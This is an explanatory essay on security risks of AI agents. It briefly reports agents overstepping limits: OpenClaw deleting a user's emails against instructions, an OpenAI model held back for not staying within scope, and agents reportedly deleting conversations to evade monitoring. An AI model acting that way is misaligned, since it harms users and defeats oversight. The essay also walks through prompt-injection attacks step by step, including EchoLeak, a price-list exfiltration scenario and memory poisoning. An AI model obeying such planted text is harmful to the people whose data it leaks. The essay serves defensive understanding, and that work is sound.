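# Security risks of AI agents, and whether they deserve the urgency given to earlier computer security crises

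## What is an AI agent, and what does securing one involve?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a user's goal. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as one that sends an email, runs a command or reads a database. People use agents to write software, arrange travel, sort mail and process invoices, often with little supervision.

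Agents pose a security problem because they act with powers that belong to someone else. An agent that handles a person's email has that person's access to the mailbox, and much of what it reads there comes from strangers. An attacker who influences what the agent reads may be able to use that person's access against them. Some researchers and security agencies think this calls for the kind of effort that followed internet worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) and SQL injection (inserting database commands through a website's forms). Whether they are right depends on how the attacks work, how well defences stop them and how much harm they have done.

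Agents are already common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey, reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Many of these agents can do little. In a November 2026 study of large US companies by PYMNTS, a publication on payments and commerce, 89 percent used agents, but only 20 percent would let one complete a task, with or without approval. Private users are a newer market. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called dots, to subscribers of its $20-a-month plan. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT in some form. Roughly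 that many people could switch on such an agent, but the number who have done so is likely to be much smaller.

Definitions of an AI agent differ slightly. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a report on an expert workshop, defines an agent as any compound system that includes at least one language model and works towards goals, typically with some autonomy, memory and tools. It doesn't define agents by behaviour alone, because a program that has learned to play Atari games also plans, acts and remembers but poses quite different risks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists much the same parts: a model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. Under both definitions, the agent is the whole system, and an attacker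 can get in through any part of it.

### How an agent works

Take an assistant that a manufacturing company has given to one of its sales managers. It can see:

- every message in her inbox, including attachments and mail from people she has never met;
- the company files that she herself can open, such as contracts, price lists and customer records;
- notes that it saved during earlier tasks.

It can search the mailbox and the files, and write and send messages in her name to anyone inside or outside the company. Unlike some products on sale, it has no tool for making payments. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's dots can sign in to websites and, once the user confirms, pay for purchases.

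Suppose the manager asks the assistant to find the delivery date that the company promised a customer called Hartmann, and to answer Hartmann's latest email. The work then runs in a loop:

1. The software around the model, often called a harness, assembles the context. This is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the manager's request.
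2. The model produces an output. Here it is a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of the mail-search tool and the word "Hartmann".
3. The harness recognises the call and runs the search. The model itself never touches the mailbox. It can only produce text on which other software acts.
4. The harness adds the result, in this case the full text of Hartmann's email, to the context.
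5. The model runs again on the longer context. Its next output calls the file search, which returns the contract, and the one after that calls the sending tool with a reply that contains the date. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer to the manager instead of another call.

Each step in this sequence depends on the text that earlier steps returned, and no programmer set the sequence in advance. Hartmann's email sits in the same context as the manager's request, and the model receives both as text. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction.

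Most agents have more than this basic loop. Memory lets the harness save text at the end of one task and add it to the context of a later one, so the manager does not have to repeat her preferences. The saved information can then remain after it is no longer needed. Disconnecting an app from Claude Duet, a personal agent from the AI company Anthropic, stops new access but does not erase what the agent has already stored from the app, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026).

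Connectors link an agent to outside services. Many developers build them on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. MCP removes the need to write separate code for every pairing of agent and service. Each connector gives the agent new tools and a new source of text, and a third party often runs the connector.

An agent may also start sub-agents, which work on parts of a task in separate contexts and return their results. This makes the work harder to follow. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, points out that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the important event happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated subtask. Another company may hold the logs of that earlier step.

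A chatbot can't act for the manager in this way. If it gives her the wrong delivery date, she may notice the mistake before she writes to Hartmann, whereas an assistant that gets the date wrong sends it to Hartmann from her address. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, deleted emails against the instructions of their owner, Summer Yue, who works on AI security and safety at Meta, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could trick an agent into deleting mail with the same tools, so the agent's reliability is also a security concern.

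### The terms of security, applied to the assistant

The long-standing basic goals of security engineering apply to agents with little change. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. The assistant would breach it by sending the company's price list to a competitor. Integrity means that nobody alters information or actions without authority. A reply that gave Hartmann a stranger's bank details instead of the company's would breach it. Availability means that a system works when people need it. An attacker could threaten it with a message that sends the assistant into endless searches until the company's budget for model calls runs out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes such "sponge attacks", which deliberately use up an agent's computing time, memory or calls to outside services.

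A trust boundary is the point in a system where information passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part. A mail server has a clear one. It stores and displays a stranger's message, and the wording doesn't change what the server does next. The assistant has to interpret the same message, so the wording can affect what it does. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, a guide to running that agent from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes email as an especially awkward case because a mailbox holds sensitive information, contains text from strangers and can be used to send information out.

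A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to enter or influence it. For the assistant, these include the inbox, which anyone who knows or guesses the manager's address can write to, every shared file that someone else can edit, every connector and the saved notes. Much of this existed before the assistant did. Strangers could already write to the manager, but they had to fool her. Now they can also target the assistant, which can act on what it reads within seconds.

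Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access the current task needs. The Hartmann task needs one email thread, one contract and permission to write to one address, but the assistant has the whole mailbox, all the manager's files and the power to write to anyone. Some assistants may have even more access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as one example of permissions that organisations grant too broadly.

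Cutting down the assistant's access is difficult because the next request will need something else, and nobody can list all the requests in advance. Nichols and colleagues call this an abstraction mismatch. Conventional access controls apply fixed rules to well-defined things such as users, files and network ports, without considering purpose. A rule can allow the assistant to send email, but it cannot express whether a particular email to a particular person serves what the manager asked for, because that depends on meaning.

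### Three separate concerns

Nichols and colleagues divide the security of agents into three concerns. The first is attacks on agents by outsiders, through routes such as prompt injection and poisoned data. The second is harm to what a user entrusts to an agent, which covers private information, credentials, computing resources and the user's goal. In their example, a user asks an agent to compare health insurance plans. If the agent misses a relevant fact, it has done the job badly but was still working for the user. If someone has set it up to steer people towards one insurer, it has betrayed the user's goal, even if the user would have picked that insurer anyway. The third concern is agents built to attack other people's systems.

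The subject here is attacks on agents and harm to what users entrust to them. The two tend to occur together. If a malicious email to the sales manager makes her assistant leak the price list, the email is an attack on the assistant and the leak is harm to what she entrusted to it. The distinction matters because the defender has different options in each case. A company can try to keep outsiders away from its files, but it cannot keep the assistant away from them because the assistant needs them to work. The company does run the assistant, so it can monitor and restrict it from within, which it could never do with a stranger's software. It has no such control over agents built as weapons, and defending against them is largely a separate field.

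### Assumptions that agents break

Existing security practice developed when people and conventional programs did the work. In June 2025, Nichols and colleagues listed five assumptions behind it that capable agents will probably break. Their list was partly a forecast, but there are now real cases to compare with each assumption.

Many systems rely on a human in the loop to make critical decisions or notice when something looks wrong. Engadget reports that Claude can now send, answer and forward messages from a Gmail account without approval if the user allows it. Asking before sending is still the default there, and Claude Duet also stops for approval before sensitive steps, so Nichols and colleagues go too far in calling the reliance on a human obsolete. The weak point is how carefully people review these requests. Anthropic itself warned, in remarks quoted by Help Net Security, that "too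 many requests teach people to tap through them". Jenkins and colleagues set a higher bar for real oversight, requiring that the person have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow.

Security tools also rely on predictable behaviour. They build a profile of what a user or program normally does and raise an alarm when it does something else. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026 because, as one of its safety executives put it, the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". The company found the problem before release, so this kind of behaviour is at least partly measurable. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model had done slightly worse on a few evaluations.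 If a newer model can be worse at keeping to its limits, a profile of normal behaviour may no longer be accurate after an upgrade.

Central control means that one team can see everything running on a company's systems and can shut it down. Dataiku, which sells AI software, commissioned a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Only 10 percent said their organisation could reliably identify and contain a problem agent within one to two hours, according to The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026). On average, 9 percent had more than 500 agents at work. The exact figure for containment deserves little weight, because Dataiku has an interest in gloomy answers and the officers were judging their own organisations, but executives don't usually volunteer that they would respond slowly in an emergency.

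Fixed boundaries between inside and outside were weakening before agents came along. Nichols and colleagues cite a survey of 4,000 IT companies in which only 18 percent had adopted every element of "zero trust", an approach that checks each request wherever it comes from. Agents weaken them further. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives an example in which a user asks Gemini, Google's AI system, why last month's electricity bill was so high. Gemini goes through billing emails, PDF statements and web pages about tariffs inside an isolated virtual machine. One email might be a fake promotion with hidden instructions to send private details to an outside link. The isolation protects other machines, but the agent still has to read the hostile text inside the protected area, next to the user's data.

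The last assumption is that logs are reliable. Investigators use them to reconstruct what happened, but an agent's logs may not match its actions, or someone may alter them before investigators read them. Madison Mills, a reporter at the news site Axios, told CBS News that the incidents under investigation at Anthropic and OpenAI include agents deleting conversations so that people could not monitor them, though her account is second-hand and gives few details. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a more mundane, hypothetical case in which an agent that installs software updates has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

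Even accurate logs may do little to help an investigator find the cause of an incident. If a stranger's email led the sales manager's assistant to send out the price list, the mail server would correctly record a message from her account. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of what was in the model's context when it produced the call to send the email, and that record would contain her private mail. Jenkins and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the records that make an agent accountable can also amount to surveillance of the people it works for.

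## How can text that an agent reads take control of it?

A stranger's email can lead the sales manager's AI assistant to send out the price list without anyone stealing her password or breaking into the mail server. Because of the way a language model handles its context, an attacker can cause this just by writing text that the assistant reads.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model runs, software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. The developer's instructions, the manager's request and Hartmann's email all go through the same conversion and reach the model as one sequence. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Every token already in the sequence can affect the result, whoever wrote it.

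The harness marks each part of the context with role tags, special tokens that show whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers also train models to put the developer's instructions above the user's and to treat tool output as information, not instructions. But the tags are in the same sequence as the text they label, and the model respects them only because of its training. A computer's processor can refuse to run anything in memory that the operating system has marked as data. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a trained model can offer the same protection only with some probability, which depends on the input.

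Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tagged real user messages as tool output and applied the classifier. In four models, the way the messages sounded outweighed their tags. The classifier still gave them an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text, and at most 20 percent of being tool output.

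Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages and ran 1,000 attempts, varying the text around the command. The agent obeyed 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 percent of the time when it registered most. An attacker normally can't forge the harness's tags but can still write like a user. The classifier results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

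Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to offer a discount. In an indirect one, the attacker plants text in something the system will read while it works for somebody else. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the system to approve it. Indirect injection is the bigger worry with agents, because the victim is a user who has done nothing unusual.

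The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing things its maker has forbidden, such as a recipe for napalm. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they see embarrassing answers as the model maker's problem.

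### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL is the language that most websites use to query their databases. Suppose a shop lets customers look up orders by surname, and a careless programmer builds the query by joining pieces of text:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '` + whatever the customer typed + `'`

If the customer types Hartmann, the database looks up Hartmann's orders. The quotation marks show where the name starts and stops. A customer called O'Brien breaks the query by accident, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database tries to read the rest as SQL. An attacker does this on purpose by typing a quotation mark followed by SQL, such as a condition that is true for every row, and the database returns everybody's orders.

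A parameterised query removes the flaw. The programmer writes the query with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of this query before it receives the customer's input. It then only compares the input with the surnames it holds, so it treats input full of quotation marks and SQL as a surname that matches nobody. This works without detecting the attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) draws the general lesson from flaws of this kind that "detection lost and structure won".

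A prompt has no such gap to fill. SQL has a fixed grammar that the database applies the same way every time, so the database can distinguish commands from values. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates orders from information, and a model has no separate step that would apply one. A developer can put the email between markers and add a warning not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering practice, but they don't create a hard boundary, because the markers and the warning are also text for the model to interpret.

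The assistant also often has a good reason to act on an email, whereas the shop's database never has a good reason to execute a surname. If Hartmann writes that the revised contract should go to a new purchasing manager, the sales manager may want the assistant to send it there. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a reported software problem. It finds that the report depends on another one and summarises both. The text it read changed the task in a way that helped the user. The researchers distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changed the task.

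So even a model that could label every token correctly would still have to decide which instructions to follow. Attackers also don't always need an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, warns that hostile data can end up in the details of a tool call even when the agent obeys no outside command. For example, the sales manager's assistant could copy a false delivery address from an email into a tool call.

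### The confused deputy

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them.

The textbook case involves a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many people share. The compiler has permission to write to the machine's billing file because it records its own use there. A user without permission to change that file tells the compiler to save some output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler open the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own. The operating system then blocks the write, even if the compiler doesn't check the file name.

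The assistant is also a deputy, since it has the manager's access and a stranger who writes to her has none. The compiler's fix would require the harness to know on whose behalf the model is making each call. But the model computes the call from both the manager's request and the stranger's email, and nothing in the call records which of them led to it. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable". He concludes that developers should reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, and should plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can use the agent's tools directly.

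He also likes a rule that Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista, worked out in an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule applies the compiler's fix to agents. It would stop the theft of the price list, but it would also stop the assistant from fetching Hartmann's contract after reading Hartmann's email, which the manager asked it to do.

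### An attack on the email assistant

Here is how the theft of the price list could go:

1. The attacker, who knows only the manager's address, sends her what looks like an enquiry from a supplier. Some of the wording is meant for the assistant. The message has no malicious attachment, so the mail server delivers it.
2. Nothing happens until the manager asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail.
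3. The harness runs the mail search and adds all the unread messages to the context.
4. The model runs on this context. If the attacker's wording works, the next output is a request to the file search for the price list. The harness carries it out, because the manager may open that file.
5. With the price list now in the context, the model produces a call to the sending tool with the list and the attacker's address. The harness sends the message from the manager's account.
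6. The model writes the summary. It may leave out the attacker's email, in which case the manager sees nothing odd.

The mail server, the file system and the harness all did what their rules permit. Only the model's choice of calls went wrong.

OpenAI found a similar attack on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to search for injections and let it test each one on a simulation of the agent. In one demonstration, a user asks for an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI has since retrained the agent against such attacks.

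The theft of the price list depends on three features of the assistant, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Without access to the company files and the mailbox, the assistant may still follow the attacker's text, but its search in step 4 finds nothing worth stealing. If the assistant never reads anything a stranger can write to, the attacker's text doesn't enter the context at step 3. If it can't send data out, it may still fetch the price list, but step 5 fails and the list stays inside the company.

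It is hard to be sure that an agent has no way to send data out. Besides tools made for sending, Willison counts anything that can load a web page or an image, or show the user a link, because the address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. He lists more than a dozen products where researchers had found such leaks by mid-2025, and writes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. Vendors can't do this for users who combine connectors from different makers. A single connector may even have all three features, as did the official MCP server of the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

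The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent that passes it can still do other damage. The resignation letter in OpenAI's example required no secrets and no outside recipient. Neither did some of the fourteen attacks on Google's Gemini assistants demonstrated in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), which used calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings or recent mail, planted text led it to delete appointments, switch on a boiler or open the windows of a flat. Other attacks did take data, such as by streaming the user's video. The researchers used only their own accounts and reported the flaws to Google in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmation requests, stricter handling of links and filters for injected text. It called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers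 had filmed the attacks.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs, and it can read the emails and files that its user can read. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that a single email to an employee could make Copilot leak company data.

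*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several safeguards in a row. The email read like a normal request to a human colleague, and Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links, but it missed this one, which was written in a less common format. The employee's program then tried to load the address automatically, as an image. Another rule blocked images from unfamiliar sites, but it allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch outside pages on request, and the data went out through that service.

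Copilot could send data out even though it had no tool for sending email, so someone checking its list of tools might have missed the risk. The press called the attack "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the message or click on anything. But in the sequence that Reddy and Gujral describe, the employee still had to ask Copilot a question, as the sales manager does in step 2.

Aim Labs reports on its *EchoLeak* page that anything in Copilot's context could leak, including past chats and any files Copilot had fetched. SC Media lists Outlook email, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams messages among the data within reach. Aim Labs thinks organisations with the default settings were very likely at risk. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability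 Database rated it 7.5.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months to resolve the flaw. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, thought this was very slow and put the delay down partly to how new the problem was. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

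There is no sign that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". CISA recorded this three days after the flaw became public, so it probably relied on what Microsoft had told it. Microsoft was best placed to know because it ran the service, but it also had an interest in reporting no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because the product was real, but it was a proof of concept with no known victims.

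Researchers showed in 2025 that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, when connected to Gmail, send out data from the inbox. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have noticed. More recently, researchers used a test email to get the Manus agent to run their code, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus warned the account's owner only after the code had run. OpenAI and Manus have fixed these flaws.

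### Is the flaw structural?

Many specialists think that developers can't train or patch this weakness away completely. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" of the architecture (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

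Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove it. They treat the model's internal representation of a piece of text as evidence about whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong at a rate of

½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible guess about whether text is trusted is wrong one time in a hundred, and the error reaches zero only at a TV of 1. For single words an overlap is certain, because "send" starts out as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, the representation also reflects the tags and the surrounding text.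 At that depth, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it, though measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible.

Their main theorem shows that no model of this type can guarantee that changing an email's wording or encoding, while keeping its meaning, will never change what the agent authorises. This property is narrower than safety from prompt injection. A model that obeyed every stranger's command, however worded, would have it and still be insecure. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately or that have a program outside the model approve tool calls.

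One objection is that people confuse data with commands too, as when an employee pays a forged invoice. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how a caller posing as a police officer persuaded managers of fast-food restaurants to strip-search their staff. It argues that such cases are rare because people know what is normal in their job and tend to stop when something feels wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison with scams because users can learn to spot them, whereas OpenAI has to find a technical fix. That is only partly right, since developers also train models to spot attacks. A more important difference is that copies of a model share their weaknesses. A trick that fools one accounts clerk may fail on the next, but text that works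 on one copy of an assistant will probably work on many others, and attackers can practise on their own accounts.

Training does help. In tests described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), small models with special training almost never fell for ready-made attacks, although attackers who kept rewriting theirs still got through in up to 10 percent of a set of hard cases. Ye and colleagues believe that models mostly memorise known attacks instead of learning to recognise where text comes from. If so, a new style of attack will keep working until developers train against it. It isn't clear whether this weakness is permanent. The Schneier on Security essay calls prompt injection "unsolvable", but also says that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from how developers train them. *Agent Security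 is a Systems Problem* offers only a conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past a boundary that exists solely inside the model.

"Never fully fixed" therefore means that no vendor can honestly promise its model will ignore every malicious email. Most attacks may still fail, and vendors can close particular holes, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak while Copilot still ran on a model that could confuse data with commands. An ordinary program can also set firm limits on the agent, such as refusing to send the price list to an unknown address whatever the model produces. Some risk will remain, and David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate it.

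## What other ways are there to attack an agent?

A rule that stops the sales manager's assistant from sending the price list to a stranger runs in ordinary software, which can have faults. The assistant's login, saved notes and connectors can have faults too. An attacker can combine these faults with prompt injection, and can exploit some of them without it.

OWASP (2025) sorted the dangers into ten categories in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The table pairs each heading, as listed by the AI testing company Giskard (2025), with an example for the manager's assistant.

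| OWASP heading | What it could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A supplier's email changes what the assistant is working on |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The assistant uses its sending tool to forward the price list |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A stranger benefits from the manager's access to contracts |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The maker of a calendar connector ships a hostile update |
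| Unexpected code execution | An attachment leads the assistant to run a program |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false address ends up in the saved notes |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges a message from the warehouse's agent |
| Cascading failures | A wrong price passes to the invoicing agent and on to customers |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The manager approves a harmful email because the assistant's explanation sounds sensible |
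| Rogue agents | The assistant keeps sending messages that nobody asked for |

The headings overlap, and the theft of the price list would fit the first three. Some of the risks don't need an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* notes that an agent can misuse a tool because a request was ambiguous or the agent had too much access. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten risks, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

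### Borrowed access

An agent uses either its user's permissions or its own account, and it identifies itself to other systems with a secret key or token. Anyone who controls the agent or steals its key or token gets the same permissions.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe an imaginary company whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through it. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so the company takes longer to notice the attack.

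Companies made most of these mistakes with ordinary programs long before agents existed. They are more tempted to give an agent broad access, though, because its tasks aren't fixed in advance. The logs are also less helpful than after a normal password theft, which may show up as a login from an unfamiliar computer, because the real agent does the attacker's work from where it normally runs.

Stolen keys cause similar trouble. The agencies warn that organisations leave keys unchanged, share them between agents or protect them badly. They also warn against checking an agent's permissions only when it starts. In another of their scenarios, an attacker compromises the scheduling component of a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on old approvals, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

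Agents in web browsers may have the widest access, because they work where the user is already signed in. Browsers normally stop one website from interfering with another, but an agent can read a message on one site and act on it in another, just as the user could. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports on demonstrations that the security firm Zenity gave in August 2026, which began with text in places such as calendar invitations and emails. Zenity's researchers got Anthropic's Claude extension to sign in to accounts with two-step login, which it did by waiting for the one-time code to arrive by email. The code is meant to stop a thief who has the password but not the mailbox, but it didn't stop the agent because the agent could use both.

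The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at another firm, Manifold Security, found a way to start Claude's browser extension without writing any text for the model. A click on a button on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, makes the extension load one of nine ready-made tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check, so any other extension with access to claude.ai could forge the click. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran at once.

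Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. The victim had to have a hostile extension installed already, and the attacker could choose only among the nine tasks. Anthropic had introduced the fixed list in May 2026 to stop other extensions from sending Claude any instruction they liked. When Manifold reported the forged click later that month, Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News still found the flaw in the version available in July. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that hostile extensions could manipulate agents in five browser products, so the weakness isn't unique to Anthropic.

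### Poisoned memory

The effect of a prompt injection normally ends with the conversation, unless the agent saves something from it. Suppose a stranger's email leads the manager's assistant to save a note that Hartmann's accounts department has a new address. The assistant answers the manager's question and the conversation ends, but three weeks later it uses the saved address and sends an invoice to the attacker.

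Christodorescu and colleagues recount an early case in which text in a document or on a website could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server in image addresses, as in EchoLeak. OpenAI responded by adding a check on the addresses ChatGPT may contact.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such an attack works when the attacker can send only one email and never sees how the agent reacts. The researchers built an imitation of a personal agent and trained a language model to write emails to it, scoring the model higher when the imitation agent saved the false memory without mentioning it to the user. They then sent the finished emails to real agent software through a working mail server, mixed in with harmless messages.

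An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of this in its reply and acted on the memory in a later session. Attacks using a single email succeeded in 49 of 56 cases on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 on an agent built with Anthropic's software and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both, so today's rates may differ. Zhang and colleagues assume that users don't watch the agent's tool calls or read its saved notes. OpenClaw's notes are plain text files that anyone with access to the machine can open, but few people are likely to read through weeks of them. Some agents check the mailbox on a schedule and contact the user only if something seems urgent, so the user may see no reply in which to spot a problem.

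The poisoned memory can stay dormant until there is something worth stealing. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that activates only when the user brings up a sensitive subject.

Part of the weakness is in the software around the model. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a test by the security firm Forcepoint in which a travel assistant visited a web page with text that human visitors couldn't see. A conventional program extracted the visible and hidden text together before the model received it, so the model lost the best clue that something was wrong, which was that some of the text had been hidden. The assistant stored the hidden text as a useful fact and later recommended the attacker's fake travel company. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine structural weaknesses behind such attacks, some in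 the models' abilities and others in the standing instructions or the design of the system.

Ordinary malware can also survive for months on a computer, but it does so as a program or a changed setting, which a scanner can look for. A poisoned memory may be one plausible sentence among hundreds, and the agent is supposed to save sentences like it. When the damage appears, an investigator has to trace it back to an email the agent read weeks earlier.

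### Tools, connectors and models from strangers

An agent's context includes the descriptions of its tools, so whoever writes a description can influence the agent before it reads any email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a genuine tool's.

A company can read a connector's tool descriptions before approving it, but they may change later. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 of them changed. Their makers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and 21 connectors that could only read data gained the ability to create, edit or delete it. The Dropbox connector went from 8 tools to 24. Users were rarely notified or asked for consent again.

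PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it gains from making the changes look alarming. Most of them are probably normal product development by companies such as Slack and Google. But a company that reviewed a connector's security in May might know little about what it can do in July. By the end of the study, 283 connectors also added general instructions to the model's context. A company called Aleph used these instructions to ask the agent to send feedback whenever a tool gave a poor result. Aleph presumably wanted to improve its product, but the feedback could include whatever confidential matter the user was working on.

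The software that carries these connections has conventional bugs too. One such bug, CVE-2025-6514, affected MCP software that hundreds of thousands of developers used. It allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on someone else's machine. Help Net Security gives its severity as 9.6 out of 10. Bugs of this type are much older than language models, and they are fixed by updating the software.

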